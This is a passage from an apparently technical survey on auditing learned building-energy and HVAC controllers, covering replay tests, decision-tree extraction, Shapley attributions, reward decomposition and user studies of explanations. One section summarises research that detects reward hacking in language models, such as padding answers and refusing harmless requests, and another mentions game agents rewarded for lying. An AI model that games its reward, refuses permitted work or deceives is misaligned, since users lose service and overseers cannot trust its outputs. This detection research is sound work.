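Where the auditor records the response also matters. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* notes that designers can take a requirement out of the reward and enforce it as a hard constraint outside the agent. If the policy asks for 14 °C and a separate rule raises that to 18 °C, the rule, not the policy, protects the occupants. Recording the command before and after the rule shows which part of the system provides the protection, and what would change if a later update removed the rule.

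### Paired replays of walking robots

Li (2026), in *When Is a Learned Command Adapter Worth It?*, applied this kind of test to walking robots. The robots' policies accepted commands for speed and direction and were frozen, so they could not be retrained. Li asked whether adding a component that adjusts the commands to each situation would save mechanical work. This question is narrower than asking what a policy prioritises, but the same design would suit both.

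A simulator can restore a robot to the same state repeatedly, so different commands can be tested from the same starting point. In the pilot, Li took 480 states of a four-legged robot, the Go2, and replayed each with the normal command and with the command scaled to 90% and 75%. Every replay then continued under the same ordinary control. Choosing the best of the three commands for each state in hindsight reduced the work by 5.2%, without reducing success or adding more than 10% to the time.

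A component that had to choose without hindsight saved only 0.68%. Some of that came from using slower commands more often, whatever the situation. Li measured this part with a random chooser that issued the same commands just as often. It saved 0.13%, so only about 0.55% came from matching commands to situations. The component's predictions of how each command would change the work were off by 11.6% on average, more than twice the saving available.

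For the main test, Li added changes of heading and turning rate and used 20 independent groups of 48 states for each case. A "Go" verdict required savings of more than 1% against both the best fixed command and the random chooser, and no more than 5% of choices could break the limits on success and time. The whole 95% interval had to meet each threshold. The verdict was "No-Go" if at least one interval lay wholly on the wrong side of its threshold, and "Abstain" otherwise. Li set these thresholds before the test.

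| Robot, and what was steering it | Saving against best fixed command | Saving against random chooser | Limits broken | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go2, direct commands | 0.60% (−0.18 to 1.22) | 0.53% (−0.30 to 0.78) | 2.1% (0.8 to 5.5) | No-Go |
| Go2, an adapter built by Li | 1.34% (0.63 to 2.03) | 0.82% (0.09 to 1.28) | 4.0% (1.8 to 6.3) | Abstain |
| Go2, MPC | 0.70% (−0.08 to 1.73) | 0.64% (−0.07 to 1.20) | 3.3% (1.2 to 5.7) | Abstain |
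| H1 humanoid, direct commands | −0.35% (−0.81 to 0.71) | 0.12% (−0.19 to 0.67) | 1.7% (0.0 to 2.7) | No-Go |

On the humanoid, the component seemed to save 0.16% of the work compared with ordinary commands, but it used 0.35% more work than a fixed 90% speed. Testing it only against ordinary commands would not have shown that a constant setting saves more.

Li also tested whether the procedure could detect a real effect. In an artificial data set where the right choice saved 20%, the verdict was "Go". Smaller effects were harder to detect. In the pilot data, adding an artificial 2% benefit left the measured gain at 0.53%, no higher than without it, and the gain passed 1% only when the benefit reached 5%. When Li hid the information needed to choose correctly, none of ten trials produced a false gain above the 1% threshold, but three exceeded 0.25%. The verdicts are therefore decent evidence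 against a large saving but little evidence for or against a small one. The whole study was done in simulation and measured mechanical work, not battery energy.

The random chooser is useful for auditing heating control in buildings. Suppose a controller lowers the heating in empty rooms and the bill falls. The auditor can simulate the same setpoints assigned to random hours. If the saving hardly changes, it came from lowering the setpoints in general, not from lowering them when rooms were empty.

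An auditor can't restore an occupied building to an earlier state, but can choose at random which days get the changed input and compare the two groups of days. The sample size is then the number of days, or of weeks if similar weather tends to last for days, not the number of ten-minute steps. Setting thresholds in advance matters just as much as in simulation, because someone who looks at fifty responses before picking a threshold will nearly always find a response that looks important.

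### Three explanations for neglect

The office controller in *Improving Building Energy Efficiency with an Indoor Environmental World Model* (2026) shows why neglect is hard to diagnose. Every five minutes, it receives the air temperature, number of occupants and their activity in each of seven zones, plus the weather and the state of the equipment. Its reward penalises the average predicted percentage of dissatisfied people, power use and changes of fan mode.

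Occupants would experience the controller as neglecting both indoor humidity and fan noise, for different reasons. Humidity affects the predicted dissatisfaction, which counts towards the reward, but it isn't among the listed inputs, so the controller may not be able to sense it. The controller can read the state of the equipment, but the reward doesn't penalise the noise of a fan that runs loudly and steadily all day.

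Suppose that people complain of humid air in a meeting room. Three tests, in this order, narrow down the cause.

- **Can it affect the humidity?** The auditor switches the cooling to manual and runs it at full output for an hour, then leaves it off for an hour in similar conditions. If the humidity is about the same both times, the equipment is the obstacle and no change to the software will help.
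- **Can it sense the humidity?** The auditor runs a humidifier while keeping the temperature steady, and watches every input to the controller. If none of them changes, the controller can't detect the problem. Checking only for a humidity sensor is not enough, because the car-cabin controller described earlier kept a quantity steady that it never measured.
- **Does it value lower humidity?** In a copy of the software, the auditor raises the humidity reading step by step, with electricity cheap and the temperature comfortable. If the commands never change within the range seen in training, the controller gives humidity no weight in those conditions.

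The third test requires an input that carries the information. Without one, behaviour can't show whether the reward accounts for dry air, so the auditor has to ask for the reward formula. The test also can't distinguish a missing reward term from one that training failed to turn into behaviour, the same ambiguity as in the overcrowded Zone 6. The occupants are neglected either way, but a missing term requires a new reward, while a training failure may only require better training.

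A controller can also pass all three tests and still serve an aim badly because it gives that aim little weight. Measuring that weight requires a price sweep or a fit.

### Controllers with known answers

Before relying on a fitted weight, an auditor can test the fitting method on controllers whose true weights are known. One person trains several controllers in a simulator, each with a different comfort weight, and keeps the weights secret. A second person gets only the logs or the software and estimates an exchange rate for each controller, with a range. If these are 90% confidence ranges, about nine in ten should contain the true rate.

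It helps to begin with MPC controllers that use a correct model of the building and a long planning horizon. Their actions are close to optimal for the stated weights, so any error comes from the audit method or from noise in the data. Trained RL controllers come next. If the audit recovers the MPC weights but not the RL ones, the likely cause is the assumption that training found the best policy, which was false for the TD3 controller in the New York office. The audit may still describe the realised trade-off correctly when it gets the reward wrong, so the second person should be scored on both.

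The weights should be spaced by ratio, for example 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 W per degree, because evenly spaced comfort weights would put most of the controllers in a narrow band of rates. Some controllers should also be trained with a reward term that the auditor doesn't expect, or without one that the auditor expects. Manjavacas and colleagues mention that Sinergym offers an exponential reward in which temperature deviations count for more than increases in power. Fitting the ordinary linear formula to a controller trained on that reward would show whether the audit detects that the formula is wrong or just returns a plausible weight.

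Published rewards can also serve as known answers for checking a test's results. If a controller was trained successfully with Jang and colleagues' reward and its inputs include occupancy, an intervention test should show that discomfort stops affecting its actions when discomfort is below the 20% threshold or the building is empty.

### A check on language models

The most extensive validation of this kind comes from language models. Developers often train these by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model trained on people's comparisons of answers scores each answer. Language models sometimes learn to exploit flaws in the scoring, such as by padding their answers. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to reconstruct the reward from the answers alone and to identify in it the flaws that the language model exploited.

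This method needs the model from both before and after training. For each prompt, it takes one answer from the trained model and four from the earlier one, then trains a new network to score the trained model's answer highest. If training shifted the model towards better-scoring answers in the way the theory assumes, the network's scores differ from the original reward only by a constant for each prompt.

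They tested this with five known reward models and three random seeds for each. The rank correlation between reconstructed and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89. They state in the introduction that it was at least 0.89 throughout, but the results table lists lower values. The reconstructed and true rewards ranked pairs of answers the same way 84 to 88% of the time. The correlation rose from 0.79 with 5,000 prompts to 0.89 with 50,000, with no further gain at 100,000.

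Beigi and colleagues then trained new models on the reconstructed rewards. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred a new model's answers to the original's 46 to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no overall preference. But a method that learns from the answers without a separate reward network did slightly better (49.6% against 48.1%), so close imitation is not strong evidence that the reconstructed reward is right.

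They looked for exploited flaws by splitting the reconstructed reward into features and flagging those that contributed unusually heavily to known bad answers. The next table reports detection as the probability that a randomly chosen bad answer scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, where 0.5 is chance.

| Flaw | Flagged features | Original reward score | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|
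| Artificial gap between reward and true quality | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Padding answers | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Refusing harmless requests | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.63 |

These are useful improvements, though the abstract's claim of over 90% precision seems high given average precisions of 0.78 to 0.84. The method can explain how a known fault gets rewarded, but it needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of each fault. Beigi and colleagues concede that this requirement limits its use against unanticipated faults.

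Several parts of the method would not carry over to a heating controller. A language model's whole answer counts as one action and is scored when it ends. A heating command changes the starting temperature for later commands, so the same comparison would recover the command's long-run advantage, not its one-step reward. Most building controllers also start training from a random network, which leaves no sensible "before" version to compare with. An auditor can draw many different answers to one prompt from a language model, but a controller with its randomness switched off always gives the same command for the same input.

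The measure of success would also have to change, because a reconstruction can correlate well with the true reward and still get the exchange rate between energy and discomfort wrong. Suppose that energy and discomfort penalties vary independently and by equal amounts, and that the true reward weights them equally. A reconstruction that gave discomfort three times its true weight would still have a correlation of about 0.89 with the true reward, as high as the best result in *IR³*. That may be good enough for finding padded answers, but in a building it would turn a true rate of 10 kWh per degree-hour into 30, so a validation for controllers should report the error in the exchange rate itself.

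## Finding which signals drive the controller

An auditor with a copy of the software can also find out which inputs the commands depend on, without considering the reward. Changing one input at a time shows this only for the situation being tested. Policy extraction and feature attribution aim to summarise the whole policy. The first trains a small set of if-then rules to imitate the network, and the second assigns each input a share of each command. Both describe how the controller uses its signals, which people easily mistake for its priorities.

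### Training a tree to imitate a network

A decision tree is a set of nested if-then rules. Each decision node compares an input with a threshold to select one of two branches, and each path ends in a leaf that contains an action.

Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder (2025), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control through Asymmetric Differentiable Decision Trees*, extracted trees from a network that controls a simulated heat pump. The network receives the hour, the indoor and outdoor temperatures and the lower limit of the comfort range, and chooses one of five power levels. The procedure is as follows:

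1. Train the network by RL, run it, and record its inputs and how it rates the five levels in each situation.
2. Find the split of these situations that lets two leaves match the network's ratings most closely.
3. Find the leaf that still differs most from the network, and split it using only the situations that reach it.
4. Repeat until the tree has the permitted number of decision nodes.

During fitting, each node assigns weights to all four inputs. Afterwards, the researchers keep only the input with the largest weight at each node. This makes the tree readable but discards information. If a node gave outdoor temperature a weight of 0.55 and indoor temperature 0.45, the finished rule would use only outdoor temperature.

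They fitted trees with 3, 7, 15 and 31 decision nodes and tested them on 14 days held out of the training data. With enough nodes, trees grown this way came closer to the network's reward than trees of the same size with every branch equally deep.

The reward subtracts 100 times the electricity cost, but the price is not among the four inputs. The network can respond to prices only as far as they follow the time of day, and no tree extracted from it could contain a rule about price. An auditor would therefore be wrong to conclude from the tree that cost had no weight.

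### A published tree in words

Gokhale, Claessens and Develder (2024), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning-based Home Energy Management Systems using Differentiable Decision Trees*, published a decision tree short enough to read aloud. It controls the battery of a Belgian household that has solar panels and pays hourly electricity prices and a charge for peak power. The central rule is to charge the battery only when both the price and the household's demand are low. A homeowner can see why, because charging while the oven is on would raise the peak that the household pays for.

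A tree of this size, with two levels of decisions, cost the household €3.47 a day on average, against €3.34 for a neural network and €4.70 for a rule-based controller. A three-level tree cost less than the network, at €3.02. These are averages over five training runs, and some runs produced a worse policy.

Gokhale and colleagues trained this tree directly rather than extracting it from a network, so the controller uses only the inputs that the tree tests. There are four inputs (price, demand, solar output and the battery's charge level), but a two-level tree has only three decision nodes, so the controller must ignore at least one input. If the tree had been extracted from a network, a missing input might only mean that the tree was too small to include it.

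In *Distill2Explain* (Gokhale, Karimi Madahi and colleagues, 2024), the same group extracted decision trees from trained networks, also for a home battery. They report that the trees beat rule-based control by about 20 to 25%.

### What the smaller tree loses

How well a tree can replace a network depends heavily on the task. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, extracted trees with up to 1,024 leaves from networks trained on ten standard test problems. Five of the results show the range:

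| Task | Network's reward | Tree's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Swimming robot | 355 | 355 |
| Balancing a pole | 500 | 488 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 149 | 233 |
| Running robot | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Two-legged walking robot | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The tree may have landed better than the network because the network was overfitted, or tuned too closely to its training experience. The running and walking robots lost about half their reward.

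A tree with 1,024 leaves is hardly readable, so Ringer and Tokic then pruned the trees. In a version of the landing task with continuous controls, the full tree earned 90% of the network's reward, a tree with 121 leaves earned 52%, and one with 32 leaves earned 78%. The results varied so much between attempts that the 32-leaf tree may have outscored the 121-leaf tree by chance.

Their best pruning method starts with the branches that the policy visits least and keeps a cut only if the average reward doesn't fall too far. This is sensible for performance but risky for an audit, because a controller's priorities may matter most in rare situations, such as a heatwave. *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning, model predictive control and decision tree-based home energy management systems* (2024) describes a similar rule, which removes any leaf whose loss worsens the overall score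 by no more than 1%. Suppose a branch handles 44 hours a year, or 0.5% of the time. The rule would delete it unless the extra penalty in each of those hours was more than twice the average hourly penalty. In that study the pruned tree is the controller, so deleting a branch changes how the home's energy is managed. If an auditor prunes a tree extracted from a network, the branch disappears only from the explanation, and the network still behaves as the branch described.

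### Why a missing input may still matter

*Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings* (Butt, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest example of a misleading omission. The team trained networks to run the battery of an office building on a research campus in Karlsruhe. The reward counts electricity costs and penalises commands that would charge or discharge the battery beyond its capacity limits. The inputs include next-hour forecasts of price and demand. The best network, trained with the A2C algorithm, earned €568 more than the existing controller on the test data.

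They then fitted a tree to this network's decisions. If the battery is more than 90% charged, the tree discharges it. Otherwise, its decision depends mainly on the battery's power, the current price, the price forecast for 30 minutes ahead, and humidity. The tree earned €29, about 5% of the network's gain. Some of the shortfall is probably because the tree can only charge, discharge or do nothing, while the network can set any current from −60 to +60 amperes.

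Next, they ran the same network on a simulated year without retraining it, and fitted a new tree to its decisions. This tree tests only the battery's charge level and the solar output. An auditor who saw only this tree would report that the controller ignores prices and forecasts, although the first tree tests both.

A tree-fitting program adds a test on an input only if the test helps the tree imitate the network on the recorded data. If prices barely changed in the simulated year, a test on price would not have helped. That may be what happened, because the description of the simulated data lists demand, solar output and grid exchange but not prices. The tree can also omit an input that is correlated with another. When the current price and the forecast nearly always rise together, for example, a test on one reproduces most of the network's response to both.

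Butt and colleagues also trained new networks with one input removed each time. Without the demand forecast, the A2C profit fell from €568 to €430, even though that forecast is not among the main inputs in the first tree. This suggests that the forecast is useful, but the evidence is weak. Removing humidity cut the profit to €33, about as much as removing the price did (€31), although humidity has no obvious relevance to running a battery. With another algorithm, PPO, removing the price raised the profit from €223 to €310. Differences between training runs probably account for much of this. Retraining also produces a different controller, so the comparison can show how useful an input can be without showing whether the original network uses it.

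An auditor who finds an input missing from an extracted tree should vary that input in the original network before calling it neglected. It also helps to report how often the tree and the network choose the same action, with separate figures for unusual conditions such as cold spells.

### Dividing a command among the inputs

Feature attribution keeps the original network and calculates how much each input contributed to a command. The usual method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a team's winnings among its members. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) describes the version for learned controllers.

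Suppose a heating controller has two inputs, room temperature and electricity price, and the room is cold and the price is high. The auditor needs the average command for each combination of known inputs, with any unknown input varying as it does in normal operation.

| Known inputs | Average heating power |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0 kW |
| Room is cold | 4.0 kW |
| Price is high | 1.0 kW |
| Both | 2.5 kW |

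If the auditor reveals the temperature first, the temperature adds 2.0 kW (from 2.0 to 4.0). If the auditor reveals the price first, the temperature then adds 1.5 kW (from 1.0 to 2.5). The temperature's Shapley value is the average of the two, +1.75 kW. The price contributes −1.0 kW when revealed first and −1.5 kW when revealed second, so its Shapley value is −1.25 kW. The two values sum to +0.5 kW, the difference between the actual command and the average one.

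With n inputs, the formula for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|!·(n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(C and i) − f(C) ]

where the sum runs over every set C of the other inputs, |C| is the number of inputs in the set, and f is the average command when only those inputs are known. The number of combinations doubles with each added input. Two inputs need four averages, but the 84 inputs of the Moroccan controller would need about 2 × 10²⁵. Beechey and Şimşek therefore train additional networks to estimate the values.

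Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, applied Shapley values to a controller for a factory's compressed-air system, which has three 30 kW compressors. They tested the controller in simulation with demand data from the factory, and on one representative day it used about 4% less energy than the installed controller. They calculated attributions for 120 randomly generated situations, using values from another 1,024 to fill in the unknown inputs.

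Air pressure contributed most to the commands, generally followed by the forecast of demand for the next five seconds, while the compressors' current output levels contributed little. Bezold and colleagues also measured gradients, which show how much the command changes when an input changes very slightly. The gradients mostly agreed with the Shapley values, but in a version with three forecast steps, one compressor's level ranked above the first forecast by Shapley value and below it by gradient. They warn that an input with a low Shapley value is not necessarily unimportant.

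A barely trained network produced an equally tidy chart that ranked a compressor level first. An auditor should therefore check that a controller works before interpreting its attributions.

Butt and colleagues reject Shapley values for RL altogether because a policy's decisions form a sequence and the attributions are unstable. This objection is fair when the values are used to explain a day's results, but it is weaker for a single command, because the division is exact once the auditor has decided how to fill in the unknown inputs. That decision still affects the answer. Filling in the unknown inputs from random situations may produce combinations that never occur, such as a hot room on a freezing night with the heating off, and these can mislead an auditor as any invented input can.

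### Reliance on a signal and willingness to trade

A large attribution for price does not show how much comfort the controller would sacrifice for cheaper electricity. Suppose that price has the same Shapley value, −1.25 kW, in two houses throughout a four-hour price peak, and each controller uses 5 kWh less in those hours than it would at the normal price. One house has thick walls and its controller warmed it before the peak, so every room stays in the comfort range even though the controller has moved electricity use to cheaper hours. The other house is half a degree too cold for all four hours, a total of two degree-hours, or one degree-hour for every 2.5 kWh avoided during the peak.

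The first house also doesn't show how its controller would behave if comfort and cost conflicted, because they didn't conflict there. Conversely, a controller that never receives the price always has a price attribution of zero, even if its reward heavily penalises energy use and it leaves people cold all winter.

The compressed-air study contains some evidence for this distinction. When Bezold and colleagues made moderate changes to the reward weights, the balance between energy use, pressure and switching changed, but the general strategy, including the response to forecasts, stayed the same. They give no attributions for the reweighted controllers, so the attributions may have changed too. But a description such as "relies mainly on pressure and forecast demand" would fit all the controllers.

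Auditors also need to check attributions against the written objective. The published compressed-air reward penalises energy use, frequent switching and pressure above a reference level, but not pressure that is too low, so the best policy would be to switch everything off. The trained controller raises output when pressure is low, so the published formula probably omits a term or a rule. The pressure attribution alone would not have revealed this mismatch.

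Beechey and Şimşek also define attributions for outcomes, which measure how much the expected total reward changes when the controller can't use an input. These are closer to what an auditor needs, but the total reward combines comfort and energy. With a simulator, an auditor could run the calculation separately for kilowatt-hours and degree-hours. If using the price input saved 5 kWh and added two degree-hours, the realised exchange rate for the controller's use of that signal would be 2.5 kWh per degree-hour.

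### Checking a tree against written limits

Extraction also lets a computer check every leaf of the tree for rules that break a stated limit, without anyone having to read the tree. An, Ding and Du (2024) did this in *Go Beyond Black-box Policies* for a simulated five-zone building in Pittsburgh and Tucson during January.

An and colleagues started with a controller that works like MPC but uses a learned model of the building. At each step, it picks the best of many random plans. Because the plans are random, its choices vary. In one situation, its chances of choosing a heating setpoint of 15 °C and of choosing 22 °C were each above 10%. They ran the controller repeatedly on many realistic situations, kept the most frequent choice for each, and fitted a decision tree to the results.

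They required three things of the tree:

- If the room is too warm, the setpoint must be below the room temperature.
- If the room is too cold, the setpoint must be above the room temperature.
- If the room is within the comfort range, it must stay there with at least a probability that the building manager chooses.

The check on the two temperature rules is exact because each leaf has only one path leading to it, and the conditions along that path define the situations the leaf handles. Suppose a leaf sets the heating to 18 °C for rooms at 19.4 °C or below when it is under 6 °C outside. The comfort range starts at 20 °C, so these rooms are all too cold, yet a room at 19 °C would get a setpoint below its own temperature. The leaf fails the check, and the program replaces its setpoint with the middle of the comfort range.

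| | Pittsburgh | Tucson |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 599 | 1,646 |
| Corrected for rooms that were too warm | 0 | 0 |
| Corrected for rooms that were too cold | 0 | 88 |
| Estimated probability of staying in range | 94.6% | 95.1% |

Finding 88 faults among 1,646 leaves is useful, and a human reader would have struggled to do it. An and colleagues describe the temperature rules as a 100% guarantee, but the algorithm they print checks a leaf only if every situation the leaf handles is outside the comfort range. It would miss a leaf for rooms between 19 and 21 °C, although some of those rooms are too cold. Their written explanation suggests a broader check, and their published code should show which version they used. Even a complete check guarantees only the setpoint, since a heater that is too small may still leave the room cold.

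The program estimates the probability by sampling situations similar to the historical records, predicting the next temperature with the learned building model, and counting how often the room stays in range. An and colleagues argue that looking one step ahead is equivalent to looking any number of steps ahead, but this is not true in general. If rooms warm by 0.2 °C per step and the limit is 23.5 °C, rooms that start at 23.0, 23.2 and 23.4 °C will all exceed the limit within three steps, but a one-step check would flag only the last. The 94.6% therefore applies to the next 15 minutes, not to a whole day.

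Extraction did not reduce performance in this study. Compared with the building's default controller, the trees saved 149.6 kWh a month in Pittsburgh and 71.8 kWh in Tucson, while the best earlier learned controller saved 129.6 and 32.5 kWh. The paper's figure of 68.4% more savings is the average of the two cities' percentage gains, about 15% and 121%. The gain in total kilowatt-hours saved across both cities is 37%. Choosing the most frequent action probably helped by removing the randomness.

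An and colleagues run the tree itself as the controller, so the check applies to the software in use. If an operator kept a network as the controller and verified only a tree that imitates it, the proof would not cover the moments when their outputs differ.

Passing the checks also reveals little about the exchange rate. In a room at 19 °C, setpoints of 20 °C and 23 °C both satisfy the rule for cold rooms, though they may reflect very different weights on comfort. The checks can also prove only that the controller stays within the limits someone has stated. A tree that switched between those two setpoints every 15 minutes could meet all three requirements while wearing out the equipment. The reward for the compressed-air system penalises frequent switching because the manufacturer limits how often the compressors may start. An and colleagues' requirements include no such limit, so their program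 would not check for frequent switching.

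## Explaining trade-offs to the people affected

Decision trees and Shapley values describe a controller by the signals it uses, which helps an engineer more than an occupant. Someone in a cold bedroom wants to know what letting the room cool achieved, and whether they would have made the same trade-off. An explanation for them has to compare aims, such as comfort and energy use.

Researchers have proposed many ways to explain learned controllers. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers. Tests of these explanations on people are less common. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier survey of 74 papers, only 16 of which included a user study.

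### A separate forecast for each aim

Many RL methods estimate, for each available action, the total reward that will follow it. Reward decomposition keeps a separate forecast for each term of the reward. For a situation s and an action a, the forecasts add up to the usual total:

Q(s, a) = Q_comfort(s, a) + Q_energy(s, a)

Each Q is an expected sum of discounted future rewards if the controller takes action a and then follows its normal policy. The simplest controllers of this kind choose the action with the highest total.

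Suppose that a heating controller can either heat now or wait an hour. It uses hourly steps, equal weights and the older Sinergym constants, so each kilowatt-hour subtracts 0.05 points and each degree-hour subtracts 0.5. Ignoring discounting, its forecasts might be:

| Forecast | Heat now | Wait an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | −0.60 (12 kWh) | −0.45 (9 kWh) |
| Comfort | −0.10 (0.2 degree-hours) | −0.35 (0.7 degree-hours) |
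| Total | −0.70 | −0.80 |

The controller heats now. The totals show only that this is better by 0.10 points. The separate forecasts show that heating now uses 3 kWh more and avoids half a degree-hour, a rate of 6 kWh per degree-hour. Under the formula, any rate below 10 kWh per degree-hour is worthwhile.

Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe how to build such a controller. A single network has shared lower layers and a separate output for each aim. In a driving simulation, it earned rewards similar to an ordinary network's, so the explanation didn't make the driving worse.

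Separate forecasts also let an auditor test directly whether an aim affects the controller's choices. Keane, Keyser and Kedziora (2025), in *Strategy Masking*, trained agents to play Coup, a card game of bluffing, with a separate forecast for the reward from lying. When they gave that forecast a weight of zero or less, the agents played more honestly and could still win. An auditor could likewise give a heating controller's comfort forecast a weight of zero, and the controller in the example above would then wait.

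PPO, SAC and TD3 choose actions with a separate policy network, so the forecasts describe what is likely to follow an action but not how it was selected. The forecasts also cover only the terms in the reward. If the reward has no term for fan noise, there will be no forecast of it.

### Forecasts over time

A total also hides when the discomfort will occur. Two degree-hours could mean four hours at half a degree too cold, or one hour at two degrees too cold just when a child is having a bath.

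Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, split the forecast by time step. If O_h(s, a) is the expected outcome h steps after action a, and γ is the discount factor, then

Q(s, a) = O₀(s, a) + γ·O₁(s, a) + γ²·O₂(s, a) + …

The outcome can be any measurable quantity, including one that the reward omits. For a building, an auditor could forecast kilowatt-hours, degree-hours and hours of loud fan operation, all in ordinary units. The method learns its forecasts for an existing policy, so the developer doesn't have to retrain the controller.

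Ruggeri and colleagues tested this on a simulated taxi that must pick up a passenger and drop them off without running out of fuel. Traffic sometimes delays the taxi. If it starts with 10 units of fuel, it will probably collect the passenger after 4 or 5 steps and drop them off after 9 or 10. With 9 units, it will probably refuel first, and the drop-off comes after step 23. A passenger would learn much more from these predictions than from two totals.

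Another comparison was between the taxi's chosen move, south, and a move east. Going south allows an early drop-off, most likely at step 7, but carries a probability of about 0.5 that the taxi runs out of fuel at step 6. Going east means refuelling first. The forecast rewards are higher overall for south, partly because the eastern route is longer. A passenger who saw the probability of running out of fuel might well disagree with the weights given to these outcomes, and an explanation should make that kind of judgement possible.

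The forecasts were accurate on average but occasionally far off. Their typical error (root mean square) was below 0.03 for every type of event. But the largest probability errors were 0.34 for running out of fuel and 0.78 for an ordinary movement, both for actions that the taxi had not chosen. A comparison with alternatives depends on the forecasts for those actions. In a simulator, an auditor can check an important forecast by running the rejected action many times.

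### Using a language model to split the reward

Many reward functions contain separate terms but return only their sum. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to rewrite the reward code so that it returns each term separately. A simulator then runs the controller forward and records how each term changes over time. As in the taxi example, the original controller does not need retraining.

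In their example, a controller uses two pumps to keep the lower two of four connected water tanks at set levels. The reward penalises the error in each level and, more lightly, abrupt changes to the pumps. When a user asked what the controller's actions were expected to achieve, the system responded with charts and text showing that the controller would first correct one tank and then reduce the errors in both.

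The user can also ask about alternatives in everyday language, for example why the controller doesn't act more cautiously or why a simple on-off rule wouldn't be enough. The language model turns the question into a different sequence of actions or writes a new rule, and the simulator shows the results. In one case, the alternative immediately improved the first tank's response but worsened the second tank's response and the overall control.

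GPT-4.1 chose the right explanation tool for about 97% of 90 test questions. This is a good result for understanding the question, but it doesn't measure whether the reward was split correctly or whether a user would understand the answer. Kim and colleagues themselves judged the explanations. An auditor should at least check that the rewritten terms add up to the original reward at every step, though this would miss a mislabelled term, such as one called "comfort" that penalises setpoint changes.

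The method needs the reward code and a simulator, so the developer or a well-equipped auditor would have to run it for the occupants.

### What people learn from these explanations

Septon and colleagues ran two experiments, one with a simulated motorway and one with the video game Ms. Pac-Man. After screening, 127 people took part in the first and 159 in the second. Each person saw several agents with different priorities. For each pair of aims, such as driving fast and changing lanes, they judged which one the agent favoured, or whether it favoured neither.

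Some participants saw only video clips of the agent. Others saw still images with bars showing the separate forecasts. Within each group, the researchers chose the scenes either at random or with an algorithm that selects decisive moments.

The bars significantly improved people's answers in both experiments. Showing decisive moments instead of random scenes helped overall only in Ms. Pac-Man. It also seemed to help when an agent's priorities were close, although those comparisons involve few people. One driving agent earned 8 points for speed and 5 for changing lanes. People who saw both the bars and the decisive moments judged it correctly 55% of the time, compared with 44% for bars and random scenes, and 18 to 26% for video alone. Guessing among the three answers would give about 33%. For a Ms. Pac-Man agent that slightly favoured eating ghosts, no group was correct more than 31% of the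 time.

The Ms. Pac-Man result is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers judged each agent's preferences from its play and its forecasts, and the bars displayed forecasts from the same network, so the experiment partly tested whether people could read a bar chart. The motorway experiment is more convincing because its correct answers came from the reward settings.

Reward bars may work better when combined with pictures of what would happen. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) again uses a motorway. Its display shows the car's actual path and, in red, the path it would have followed after its second-best action. In two studies, people ranked the agent's preferences more accurately with both the paths and the bars than with either alone. In an earlier strategy-game experiment by Anderson and colleagues, summarised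 by Amitai and colleagues, only bars combined with a map of the influential parts of the screen gave a statistically significant improvement over no explanation.

An auditor should compare the controller's chosen action with an alternative that differs enough for people to care about the result. For many heating controllers, the second-best action would be too similar. If the controller sets 21 °C, its second choice may be 20.5 °C, and the two outcomes would look almost the same.

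Towers and colleagues got more discouraging results. They trained agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with four different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as fast as possible. One hundred people then tried to identify an agent's goal from four types of explanation, answering four questions for each type. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
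|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of total reward at each of the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Map of the influential parts of the screen | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People thought they understood the description of the next action almost as well as the video, but the description barely helped them. When they were "very confident" in an answer based on it, they were right only 21% of the time. An operator who asks occupants whether an explanation was clear will therefore learn little about whether they understood the controller.

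The reward forecast beat guessing mainly because of one goal. Losing a life was the only goal with negative rewards, so people could recognise it from the sign, and they got it right 50.5% of the time. They averaged about 30% on the other three goals. The forecasts did not name any goals, and each agent had only one, so the result is stronger evidence against showing people unlabelled reward points than against reward decomposition.

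In all these experiments, people identified an aim or ranked aims, but nobody had to estimate an exchange rate between aims or decide whether they agreed with it.

### A robot that shows the route it rejected

Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan tested that judgement in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (2020). Their simulated robot delivers packages in a building and has three aims: arriving quickly, avoiding collisions, and keeping out of private areas. A planner gives each aim a weight and finds the route with the lowest weighted cost.

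A contrastive explanation compares what a controller did with something else it could have done. Here, the planner searches for a route that improves one aim by a worthwhile amount while keeping the others as good as possible. It repeats this search for each aim, giving up to three alternatives. If no route can improve an aim, the explanation is that the current route is already the best for it.

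For each alternative, the software shows the route on a map and fills in a text template. The text lists the alternative's advantages and disadvantages and explains that the robot rejected it because the advantages did not outweigh the disadvantages. In one of the paper's examples, the rejected route is 5 minutes shorter but adds 0.4 to the expected number of collisions. If the routes are otherwise equal, then under the robot's weights one collision must count at least as much as 12.5 minutes (5/0.4). A second rejected alternative that is safer but slower would put an upper limit on that number of minutes.

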